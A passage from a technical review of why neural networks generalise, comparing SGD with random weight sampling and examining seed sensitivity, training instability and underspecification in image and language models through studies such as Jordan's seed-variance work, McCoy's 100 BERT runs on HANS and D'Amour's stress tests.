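They also report that with all three techniques, the weights of ResNet18 moved a distance 12.4 times the size of the final weights. The starting weights must then have been at least 11.4 times as large as the final ones, so much of this figure reflects shrinking. The distance was about equal to the size of the starting weights.

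The main limitation is that Liu and colleagues designed the start to be bad. From ordinary starts, the test accuracy of plain SGD had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, whereas the bad start lowered it by 29 points. The experiment therefore shows that starting weights can badly harm generalisation, but not that they usually do.

Training on random labels doesn't always do harm. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then continued training them on other CIFAR-10 images. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it. The paper attributes the harm to later layers that had become too specialised.

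### Guessing weights until they fit

Networks that fit the training data but generalise poorly seem to be common. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes an optimiser built to look for them. It easily found them close to every point on the path that SGD took, yet SGD avoided them.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, argue that SGD can find solutions that generalise well without any special preference for them. Their *volume hypothesis* is that, among weights that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that generalise badly. If so, almost any method that finds a fit would probably find one that generalises well.

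One experiment used *guess and check*, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and repeats until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. The network was LeNet, with more than 10,000 weights, and it had to distinguish two classes of image from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Guess and check reached a test accuracy similar to SGD's, although the same network could also fit the training data while misclassifying all 10,000 test images.

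The training sets had only 2 to 32 images. If a random network had an even chance of getting each label right, about one network in 4 billion would fit all 32 labels, so sampling networks at random is impractical for much larger training sets. For larger samples, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches and again found accuracies similar to SGD's. They acknowledge that these searches don't test the volume hypothesis directly.

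The comparison with SGD also depends on grouping networks by training loss, after rescaling the weights. Chiang and colleagues note in slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

The hypothesis is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues, because a local search that starts next to a bad solution can end there even if bad solutions take up little space overall.

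Volume doesn't help, however, when the data don't determine what matters for generalisation. In Example B, suppose we draw both weights uniformly from −1 to 1 and keep the pairs that fit the data. The difference d is then uniform between −1 and 1, so the average error after the shift is 4m/3, compared with m for gradient descent from zero.

### Counting the functions that SGD finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often SGD and random sampling produce a given *function*, meaning a particular list of answers on a test set. For each setting, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts, stopped each one when it first fitted the training set, and counted how often each list of answers appeared.

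The corresponding probabilities for random sampling form a Bayesian posterior. The prior is the distribution of the random weights, and the data rule out every network that makes a training error. Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior with Gaussian processes instead of sampling such networks directly. Gaussian processes describe random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide.

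The two sets of probabilities agreed closely across several architectures and SGD variants, on binary tasks with images, film reviews and radar data. Posterior probabilities varied between functions by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions were simple and had low test error. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise, and that the choice of optimiser has a second-order effect.

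This conclusion depends on ordinary random starts. Mingard and colleagues describe the probability that SGD finds a function as a measure of how many starting points lead to it, and the start that Liu and colleagues constructed would be extremely rare among random starts. The Gaussian process approximation also matters, since Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences between Bayesian networks and ordinary training when they sampled from finite networks.

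### A bad start in the comparison itself

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that SGD matched guess and check because its starting weights were poorly chosen. Chiang and colleagues had also drawn these weights uniformly from −1 to 1. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network classifies the training images correctly, and SGD practically stops.

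Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNet networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check to tell apart the digits 0 and 7, using 16 training images. With the original initialisation, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. When they scaled the starting weights in the usual way, according to the number of inputs to each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. The scale made no difference to guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this network by a positive number doesn't change which class the network chooses.

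SGD was also started from networks found by guess and check. In almost all cases, further training improved test accuracy, and the results were as good as from an ordinary initialisation. Starting from a network that already fits the true labels is therefore not harmful in itself, unlike starting from one that fits random labels.

Widening the networks improved SGD but made almost no difference to guess and check, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this effect to the architecture, but caution that it may not hold for larger training sets. They used at most 32 images in these comparisons.

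Even the narrowest network generalised well after training on 400 images. Good weights therefore existed for that network, but SGD did not find them when it had few examples. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests that the weights found with more data also fit the smaller data set, but occupy a smaller volume of weight space than the other solutions that fit it.

### Larger training sets

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that earlier results disagree because the training sets differed in size. They contrast Peleg and Hein's experiments with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used more data and found that typical low-loss networks often generalised as well as those trained with highly tuned SGD.

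To test sizes in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1. They estimated how many of these networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. Guessing would have taken far too long, so they used an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time and increasingly avoids accuracy combinations it has already visited, which leads it to very rare networks. Some runs still took more than three weeks.

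They compared the most common test accuracy among perfectly fitting networks with the accuracy of gradient-based training. The smallest of their three networks had about 76,000 weights and gave these results when gradient descent used the full training set at every step:

| Data set | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap (percentage points) | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
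| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 42% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 50% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 54% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 38% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 28% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that its advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. When the training set grew from 30 to 300 images, the advantage shrank in all 12 comparisons, which covered three networks, two data sets, and gradient descent with and without small batches. From 300 to 600 images, it grew in four of them.

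The trend also depends on how we measure the advantage. On MNIST, the gap in percentage points fell partly because both methods had fewer errors left to remove. The last column, calculated from the reported figures, gives the share of random sampling's errors that gradient descent avoids. This share rose on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the advantage shrank by both measures.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume of the region around a trained network in which the network's behaviour stays much the same. The estimated volume is smaller for networks trained to generalise badly than for ordinary ones. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but the paper claims only that its estimates correlate with the true volumes.

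### When random sampling provably fails

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the recovery of a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, a problem simple enough for proofs. The rows of a low-rank matrix are combinations of a few basic patterns. The network represents the matrix as a product of several weight matrices.

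For example, if a 2 × 2 matrix has rank one, its first row is (1, 2) and its second row begins with 3, the last entry must be 6. A wide network can represent any value for that entry, so it needs some bias toward low rank to find the right one.

Alexander and colleagues prove that, as the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights at random and ignoring the data. The example suggests why. Each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, so in a very wide linear network the four entries behave like independent normal variables. Matching the first three entries then gives no information about the fourth, which is centred on 0 instead of 6. Earlier work proved that gradient descent from small starting weights generalises well on problems of this kind, so the difference in generalisation here comes from the optimiser.

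Adding layers has the opposite effect. For linear networks with suitably scaled random weights, Alexander and colleagues prove that the guess-and-check method approaches perfect generalisation as depth grows. A long product of random matrices is usually close to rank one, so the architecture itself favours simple solutions.

The result on width agrees with Peleg and Hein, who found that only SGD benefited from wider networks, but the result on depth does not match their experiments. But Pakman and colleagues found that widening a network improved random sampling too. The relative importance of optimiser and architecture seems to depend on the network and the task.

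### Random networks that contain a simpler one

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give conditions under which random sampling does work. They consider a network of width W and depth D with continuous weights, chosen evenly from all the settings that fit the training data. Suppose a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, closely approximates the true function. Then, with high probability, the large network's error rate on new data is at most of order

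wdWD/n,

where n is the number of training examples and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors and constants. An error here means a prediction that misses the true value by more than a small tolerance.

The large network can compute the small network's function in a huge number of ways. For example, if each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1, a spare hidden unit with ten inputs and an output weight of 0 can have any of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of input weights without changing the function. Each further spare unit multiplies this number again. With continuous weights, an output weight of exactly 0 has zero probability, so Madhow and Wang had to show that enough solutions still work after small changes to every weight.

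For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The guarantee therefore depends much more on how simple the truth is than a count of weights would suggest. Even without the omitted factors, a bound of 10% would still require 3 million examples.

The guarantee extends to training sets with some wrong labels, even though the network must fit the wrong labels too. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is of order Wε once there are enough data and layers. For a network of width 1,000, the bound is useful only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

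Madhow and Wang call their random choice the "dumbest possible" learning rule because it isn't biased towards any of the weights that fit the training data. Plain SGD from the initialisation that Liu and colleagues constructed is biased towards fits close to a network that has memorised random labels, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

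## Training runs that separate after a tiny change

The networks that first memorised random labels started their later training from weights far from an ordinary initialisation. Two runs can also end at different networks when their starting points are almost identical. This is a clear example of optimisation sensitivity, but it explains poor generalisation only if some of the resulting networks generalise worse than others.

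### Copying a run and changing one copy

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the basic method in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random data order and different random image alterations. They then checked whether the two finished networks lay in the same low region of the error surface. Most networks failed this check when copied at the very start of training. ResNet-20 passed on CIFAR-10 when copied after 3% of training, and the larger ResNet-50 passed on ImageNet when copied after 20%.

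In this design the two copies keep receiving different random treatment until the end, so it can't show how large a single disturbance has to be. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all the later differences:

1. Train a network up to a chosen step.
2. Copy it and change the copy's weights slightly.
3. Train both networks to the end with the same data order, the same image alterations and arithmetic that always gives the same result.
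4. Compare the finished networks.

Without the change in step 2, the two networks came out identical, so any difference that appears when the change is made comes from that change.

Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of perturbation and expressed the size of each as a percentage of the overall size of the network's starting weights. A batch perturbation moves the weights in the direction given by one extra batch of training examples, as an additional training step would. A Gaussian perturbation adds independent random noise to the weights.

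### Distances and barriers

The simplest way to compare two networks is the distance between their weights, the square root of the sum of squared differences. This doesn't show whether a hill separates them on the error surface. To find out, Kwok and colleagues calculated the training loss ℓ at points on the straight line between the two sets of weights, θ and θ′. The *loss barrier* is the largest value of

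ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1. It measures how far the loss on the path rises above a straight line between the losses at the two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, they treat the networks as belonging to the same basin.

A barrier doesn't prove that two networks behave differently, because hidden units can swap places without changing a network's output. Take a network with two hidden units,

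f(x) = max(a₁x, 0) + max(a₂x, 0),

and let the true function be |x|, with x uniform on [−1, 1]. The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both fit it perfectly. With small steps, gradient descent reaches the first solution from (0.0001, −0.0001) and the second from (−0.0001, 0.0001), so a change of less than 0.0003 in the starting weights decides where training ends. Halfway between the solutions both weights are 0, and the network outputs 0 for every x, with an average squared error of 1/3. The barrier is therefore 1/3, although the two networks compute the same function.

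For this reason, Kwok and colleagues also measured the distance and the barrier after matching the hidden units, using an algorithm that reorders one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. In the example above, this would remove the barrier completely.

It is also a mistake to infer from a barrier of zero that two models will behave alike after the shift. In Example B, the valley floor is a straight line, so the barrier between any two trained models is zero, but they can still behave very differently after the shift.

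The last measure compares the two networks' internal activations. For each network, it calculates how similar the activations of the last block of layers are for every pair among 1,000 images. It then compares these similarities between the two networks. The result is an angle, which is 0 degrees if the similarities match perfectly and 90 degrees if they are unrelated.

### How small a change is enough

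The main experiment trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. A batch perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training led to a large barrier at the end. Kwok and colleagues then applied a perturbation of this scale to only some of the weights, and found that changing a single weight out of roughly a million was enough. The change was much smaller than the rounding differences that hardware normally introduces.

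This extreme sensitivity fades quickly. The same perturbations caused much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them about 125 steps (0.5%) into training, while the learning rate was still rising towards its full value. In the second half of training, only perturbations of about 10% produced any barrier. At the start, both kinds of perturbation produced high barriers, so this early sensitivity doesn't depend on pushing the weights in a particular direction.

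Matching the hidden units did not lower the barriers. A better matching algorithm might, but Kwok and colleagues consider this unlikely because the one they used does lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights. The activations also differed more when the perturbation was earlier or larger. The perturbed networks therefore seem to compute different functions, unlike the two solutions for |x|.

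Raising the learning rate more gradually made training more stable, as did using a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two helped further but did not eliminate the barriers caused by perturbations at the start of training. Kwok and colleagues report in their main text that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but report the opposite for both in their appendix.

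The name "butterfly effect" comes from the study of chaos, where small differences grow exponentially. The same could happen in training. In a simple approximation, each step of gradient descent multiplies a small difference between two runs by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size and h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the difference. This factor is below 1 in Example A and exactly 1 along the valley floor in Example B. If h is negative, or greater than 2/η, the difference grows. At a growth rate of 1% per step, a difference of 0.0001 would reach 1 after about 930 steps.

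But the measurements don't fit this approximation well. Neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The size of the initial perturbation also made almost no difference to the growth curves, whereas the approximation predicts that a perturbation ten times as large keeps the runs ten times as far apart. Kwok and colleagues don't settle what makes the runs separate at the rate they observed.

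### Starting from a trained network

*Fine-tuning* means taking a network trained on one task and training it further on another. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They also did the reverse. When fine-tuning began from a late stage of the first task, perturbations of up to 1% produced barriers of at most 0.01. Networks taken from an early stage were much less stable.

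The weights nevertheless moved apart. In the runs from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, an early perturbation of 0.001% led to a final distance of 39.4, and one a thousand times larger led to 40.4. The barrier was zero in both cases, so distance alone would be a misleading measure of how much the outcome depends on small differences.

Longer initial training (pretraining) doesn't always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining on general text. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw the same trend when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with a billion parameters, on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. They suggest that a model may fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle.

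The version of BERT with the most pretraining had the largest barriers, but it was also the most accurate after fine-tuning. Its accuracy on QNLI, a task that involves deciding whether a passage answers a question, was 91%, compared with 89% for the middle version and 84% for the one with the least pretraining. More pretraining probably improved accuracy for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't show that instability is harmless, but it does show that a high barrier doesn't mean a model is poor.

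The same is true of the image networks trained from scratch. Test accuracy averaged between 88% and 90% in every setting, and Kwok and colleagues found no relationship between barrier height and accuracy.

### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, mean test accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds reached more than 95%. Those seeds made about a tenth fewer errors than the average run, which looks like a real advantage.

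To test whether some seeds produce better networks, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and measured every network on both. If they do, the networks that do well on one half should also do well on the other. This was true after short training, but after 64 passes through the training data the correlation nearly disappeared. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter beat the second-half average by only 0.02 percentage points.

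An idealised example shows how test scores can vary between networks when true accuracy doesn't. Suppose every trained network classifies 90% of all possible images correctly and has an even chance of being right on each of the others, independently from image to image. Every network then has a true accuracy of 95%. A test set of 10,000 images contains about 1,000 that each network gets right or wrong by chance, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points. With a million test images, it would be about 0.016 points.

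The real networks come close to this. Jordan found that, after accounting for how difficult each image is, knowing whether a network gets one test image wrong barely helps predict whether it will get another wrong. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% another. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would classify both correctly, and the actual figure was 21.83%.

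If all the errors are independent, the variance of test accuracy is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of networks that misclassify image i. For the networks trained for 64 passes, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. With a normal distribution of that width, about three runs in 60,000 would exceed 95% by chance alone.

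Any variance beyond this prediction indicates real differences between networks. Jordan proves that the excess, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on the whole distribution that the test images come from. His estimates, as standard deviations in percentage points, were:

| Network and task | Spread of test accuracy | Estimated spread of true accuracy |
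|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned on paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned on paraphrases | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Optimisation sensitivity therefore has almost no effect on the average accuracy of the fully trained image networks. Nearly all the variation in the first row, after only four passes, reflects real differences, but longer training removes them.

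BERT-large is an exception. Its test accuracy varied by more than 15 points between fine-tuning runs, and most of this variation was real. A learning rate that is too high can also create real differences. For the CIFAR-10 networks, doubling the best learning rate increased the spread of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy rose fivefold. The last exception Jordan found is test data from a different distribution.

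In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) argues that researchers who work on language should tune the seed like any other setting, by trying several and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Given these results, this should produce a better model for BERT-large, but for the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks it would mostly select for luck on the held-out images. Jordan's split test can distinguish the two cases, but it requires many runs.

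### Equal accuracy and different mistakes

Networks with the same accuracy can still get different images wrong. Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training and kept everything else the same. After 128 passes through the data, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, on average. Networks trained with different starting weights, data order and image alterations disagreed on 5.19%, so by this measure, changing one weight by 0.1% had almost the same effect as changing all of these.

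Each source of randomness alone produces about as much variation as all of them together. When Jordan changed only the starting weights, the spread of test accuracy after 64 passes was 0.158 percentage points, compared with 0.160 when he changed everything. Varying only the data order or only the image alterations gave about the same spread. Fixing the starting weights alone would therefore not make the results more consistent.

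The rate of disagreement is also close to the networks' error rate, which was 5.58% after 64 passes. The same is true in the idealised example, where two networks disagree on 5% of all images (half of those where the outcome is random) and each network gets 5% wrong. Jordan traces this to an earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues. If 30% to 40% of independently trained networks label each image in some group "cat", then about 30% to 40% of the images in that group really are cats. When this holds exactly in a task with two classes and all networks have the same true accuracy, the variance of test accuracy is the error rate divided by 2n. Jordan checked this formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it predicted the spread of scores accurately.

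Even when every seed is equally accurate, some of the errors depend on the seed. An ensemble can remove some of these errors because the combined vote is usually correct when most of the networks classify an image correctly. In one of Jordan's comparisons, networks trained without data augmentation had an average accuracy of 87.5%, and a large ensemble of them reached 91.2%. The ensemble made about 30% fewer errors than the average network, a much larger gain than choosing the best single seed would have given. Most of the networks share the remaining errors.

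Kwok and colleagues found a similar benefit on a small scale. For ResNet-20, averaging the outputs of the original and perturbed networks gave higher accuracy when their activations differed more. They did not see this pattern when they fine-tuned transformers on CIFAR-100.

### Pretraining a language model again

Pretraining a large language model is so expensive that developers rarely repeat it just to measure the effect of the seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did so for small models. They added nine new runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50. All the runs used the same collection of English text, but the seed changed the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches.

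Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, and larger models did better, as expected. But as with the image networks, models with similar scores gave different answers to many questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of them.

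Two of the ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model were clearly worse. Their loss spiked during training, and their test accuracy dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues also tracked statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, and used them to divide training into stages. The normal runs went through the stages in order. The two outliers entered one stage too early, never made the usual transition out of it, and later fell back to an earlier stage. These signs appeared long before the test scores fell, but reliably forecasting final accuracy still took about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

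The outliers are good evidence that optimisation sensitivity can cause poor performance, because eight other runs with the same architecture and training text did better. Unlike the outliers, the networks that Kwok and colleagues studied reached different solutions of similar quality. In the outlier runs, training itself went wrong, and a developer could notice the spikes in the loss without testing the model on new data.

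Separate runs may also become more alike as training continues. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions first converged sharply, then diverged sharply. They later began to converge again slowly, faster in larger models but not at all in the smallest. Predictions for frequent words were more consistent across seeds than those for rare words.

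*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports greater variation, with large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The differences remained substantial when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights varied. Scores on one benchmark, HellaSwag, were relatively stable, as was the models' ability to predict ordinary text.

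Part of this variation could be the luck that Jordan describes, since many benchmarks are small. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with four options each, and every model reliably answers half of them correctly and guesses the rest. The scores would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, and the best and worst of eight seeds would typically differ by almost 3 points, even though the models had the same true ability. Splitting each benchmark in half, as Jordan did with CIFAR-10, would help show how much of the variation is real.

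Averaging over many tasks reduces this kind of noise. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three pretraining seeds gave average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 over a range of tasks, but scores on a single test of grammar varied by 1.6 points. The paper studies the effect of adding a short phase of artificial exercises before pretraining, which raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed. On the grammar test, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a single run could have given the wrong impression of whether the exercises helped.

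The choice of training data can matter more than the seed. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web pages for pretraining, using a model with 400 million parameters and five seeds for each. Scores averaged 0.154 with one collection and 0.142 with the other, and the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.004 for both. Every run on the first collection scored higher than every run on the second.

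## Equal test scores, different behaviour on new data

The fully trained image networks in Jordan's study were almost equally accurate, but only on test images that resembled the training images. Models with similar scores on data like their training data can still behave very differently on other data, as in Example B. Researchers have found the same pattern in language and image models.

### One hundred copies of BERT

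McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top of BERT.

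On new MNLI pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The runs also tended to make the same mistakes. Of the 9,815 pairs, 6,526 were labelled correctly by every run and 526 incorrectly by every run. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of pairs that expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This goes wrong with "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The results for all five kinds of pair on which the shortcut fails were:

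| Why word overlap misleads | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive verb | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All five kinds | 5% | 55% | 28% |

These differences are too large to be luck. If every run had the same 19% chance of getting each swapped pair right, independently of the others, the standard deviation across runs would be about 4 percentage points on a test of only 100 pairs. The actual standard deviation was 17 points. The better runs also weren't just more reluctant to answer that one sentence implies another, because every run was right at least 93% of the time when the words overlapped and the first sentence did imply the second.

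### Whether any run found a good solution

Misspecification can't explain why one run scored 0% on the swapped pairs and another scored 66%, because both networks came from the same hypothesis space. It could still explain some of the errors that the runs share. Guessing would give 50% on these pairs, and no run scored above 55% overall across the five kinds. The hypothesis space therefore contains networks much better than the typical run produces, but the experiment doesn't show that it contains a good one. Every run failed on passive verbs, which is equally compatible with a limited hypothesis space and with training that never favours the right solution.

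Disagreement between seeds isn't enough to rule out misspecification, because a model can be misspecified and underspecified at once. Suppose we combine Examples A and B. The truth is y = x₁², with x₁ uniform on [−1, 1], the model predicts c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is a copy of x₁ in the training data. Training leads to c = 1/3 and w₁ + w₂ = 0, and the difference d = w₁ − w₂ again keeps its starting value. If x₂ then becomes −x₁, the average squared error is

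4/45 + d²/3.

Changing the seed can change the error due to optimisation, but it cannot remove the error due to misspecification. Evidence against misspecification therefore has to come from a run that does well on new data, not from the spread of scores across seeds.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the error surface has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small differences between runs decide where each one ends up. Later work partly supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues divided the 100 networks into two groups by whether a path of low loss connected them, and that these were essentially the same groups as those given by scores on the misleading pairs. The networks that did better used grammatical structure, while the others treated a sentence more or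 less as an unordered bag of words.

Here, the barriers separate solutions that generalise differently, but an ordinary test doesn't reveal the difference. Example B differs because all its solutions lie along one valley. The image networks that separated after a tiny change in their weights also differ, because the height of the barrier was unrelated to ordinary test accuracy.

### Stress tests for underspecification

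D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different functions from the hypothesis space whose error on the training distribution is close to the lowest possible. Error on a test set from that distribution then gives no grounds for preferring the functions that behave well on other distributions.

To look for underspecification, they trained the same model several times with small changes, usually just a new seed, and checked that the ordinary test scores were nearly equal. They then ran *stress tests*, which examine behaviour that ordinary tests don't measure. There are three kinds:

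- A stratified test compares accuracy between groups in the test data, such as patients with different skin types.
- A shifted test uses data from a different distribution, such as blurred images.
- A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

In one application, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The shifted tests used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, and corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

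| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On some corruptions, the random seed affected networks' scores more than ten times as much as it did on ordinary images. A network's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of how well it would do on corrupted ones.

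D'Amour and colleagues tested whether chance could explain these differences by calculating how much the scores would vary if errors were distributed randomly among the networks. On ordinary ImageNet images, the variation was consistent with chance, which agrees with Jordan's results. On ObjectNet, the variation was larger than chance would explain, with a p-value of 0.002 for ResNet-50 and a smaller one for BiT.

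Still, the seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the average accuracy of ResNet-50 by 56 points, and a network two standard deviations above the average would recover only about 5 of them. The remaining error is shared across seeds. It could come from the hypothesis space, but underspecification could also cause it, because a handful of seeds covers only part of F*. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative for this reason. Similarly, nearly every seed missed the perfect solution in Example B when the starting weights were small.

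### Stereotypes, cameras and genes

The second main application concerned gender stereotypes in BERT. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the model five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The models' scores correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. The contrastive test measured whether a model scored a sentence about, say, a doctor walking as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The researchers then compared the results for many professions with the share of women in each.

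A model that ignored gender would show no correlation with these employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seed. On a second task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The seed therefore affected how strongly a model relied on the stereotype, but all the models relied on it to some extent, so changing the seed wouldn't have removed the problem.

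D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies from different starting weights and tested them on images from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these images than on the ordinary test set. The new set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary one, but the difference in variation was still statistically significant after they allowed for the smaller size (p = 0.007).

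The closest real counterpart to Example B is predicting pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together in groups, so a linear model can use any one variant from a group with almost the same result. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models, choosing a variant at random from each group. The models were about equally accurate for British patients, but their accuracy varied much more for patients from other backgrounds. The correlation between a model's rank in the first population and its rank in the second was only 0.135. Sensitivity to arbitrary choices can therefore arise even when fitting the model is easy, since the researchers, not an optimiser, chose the variants.

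They also analysed random feature models mathematically. Two very wide models with different random features have the same error on ordinary data, but one can find a small shift of the inputs that triples one model's error and hardly affects the other's. Unlike adversarial examples that transfer between networks, this shift is specific to one model, which shows that the random seed can matter for some kinds of vulnerability even if it matters little for others.

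### Same or different

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to decide whether two objects in an image are identical. Earlier researchers had argued that neural networks struggle to learn this relation, though honeybees can.

Tartaglini and colleagues trained one of the networks, an image transformer called ViT-B/16, on 6,400 images of squiggles. When it started with random weights, it classified 51.7% of new squiggle images correctly, barely better than guessing. When it started with weights from CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images, it reached 99.6%. It also reached between 96.7% and 99.1% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, although the 6,400 training images showed only squiggles. These accuracies are medians over five seeds.

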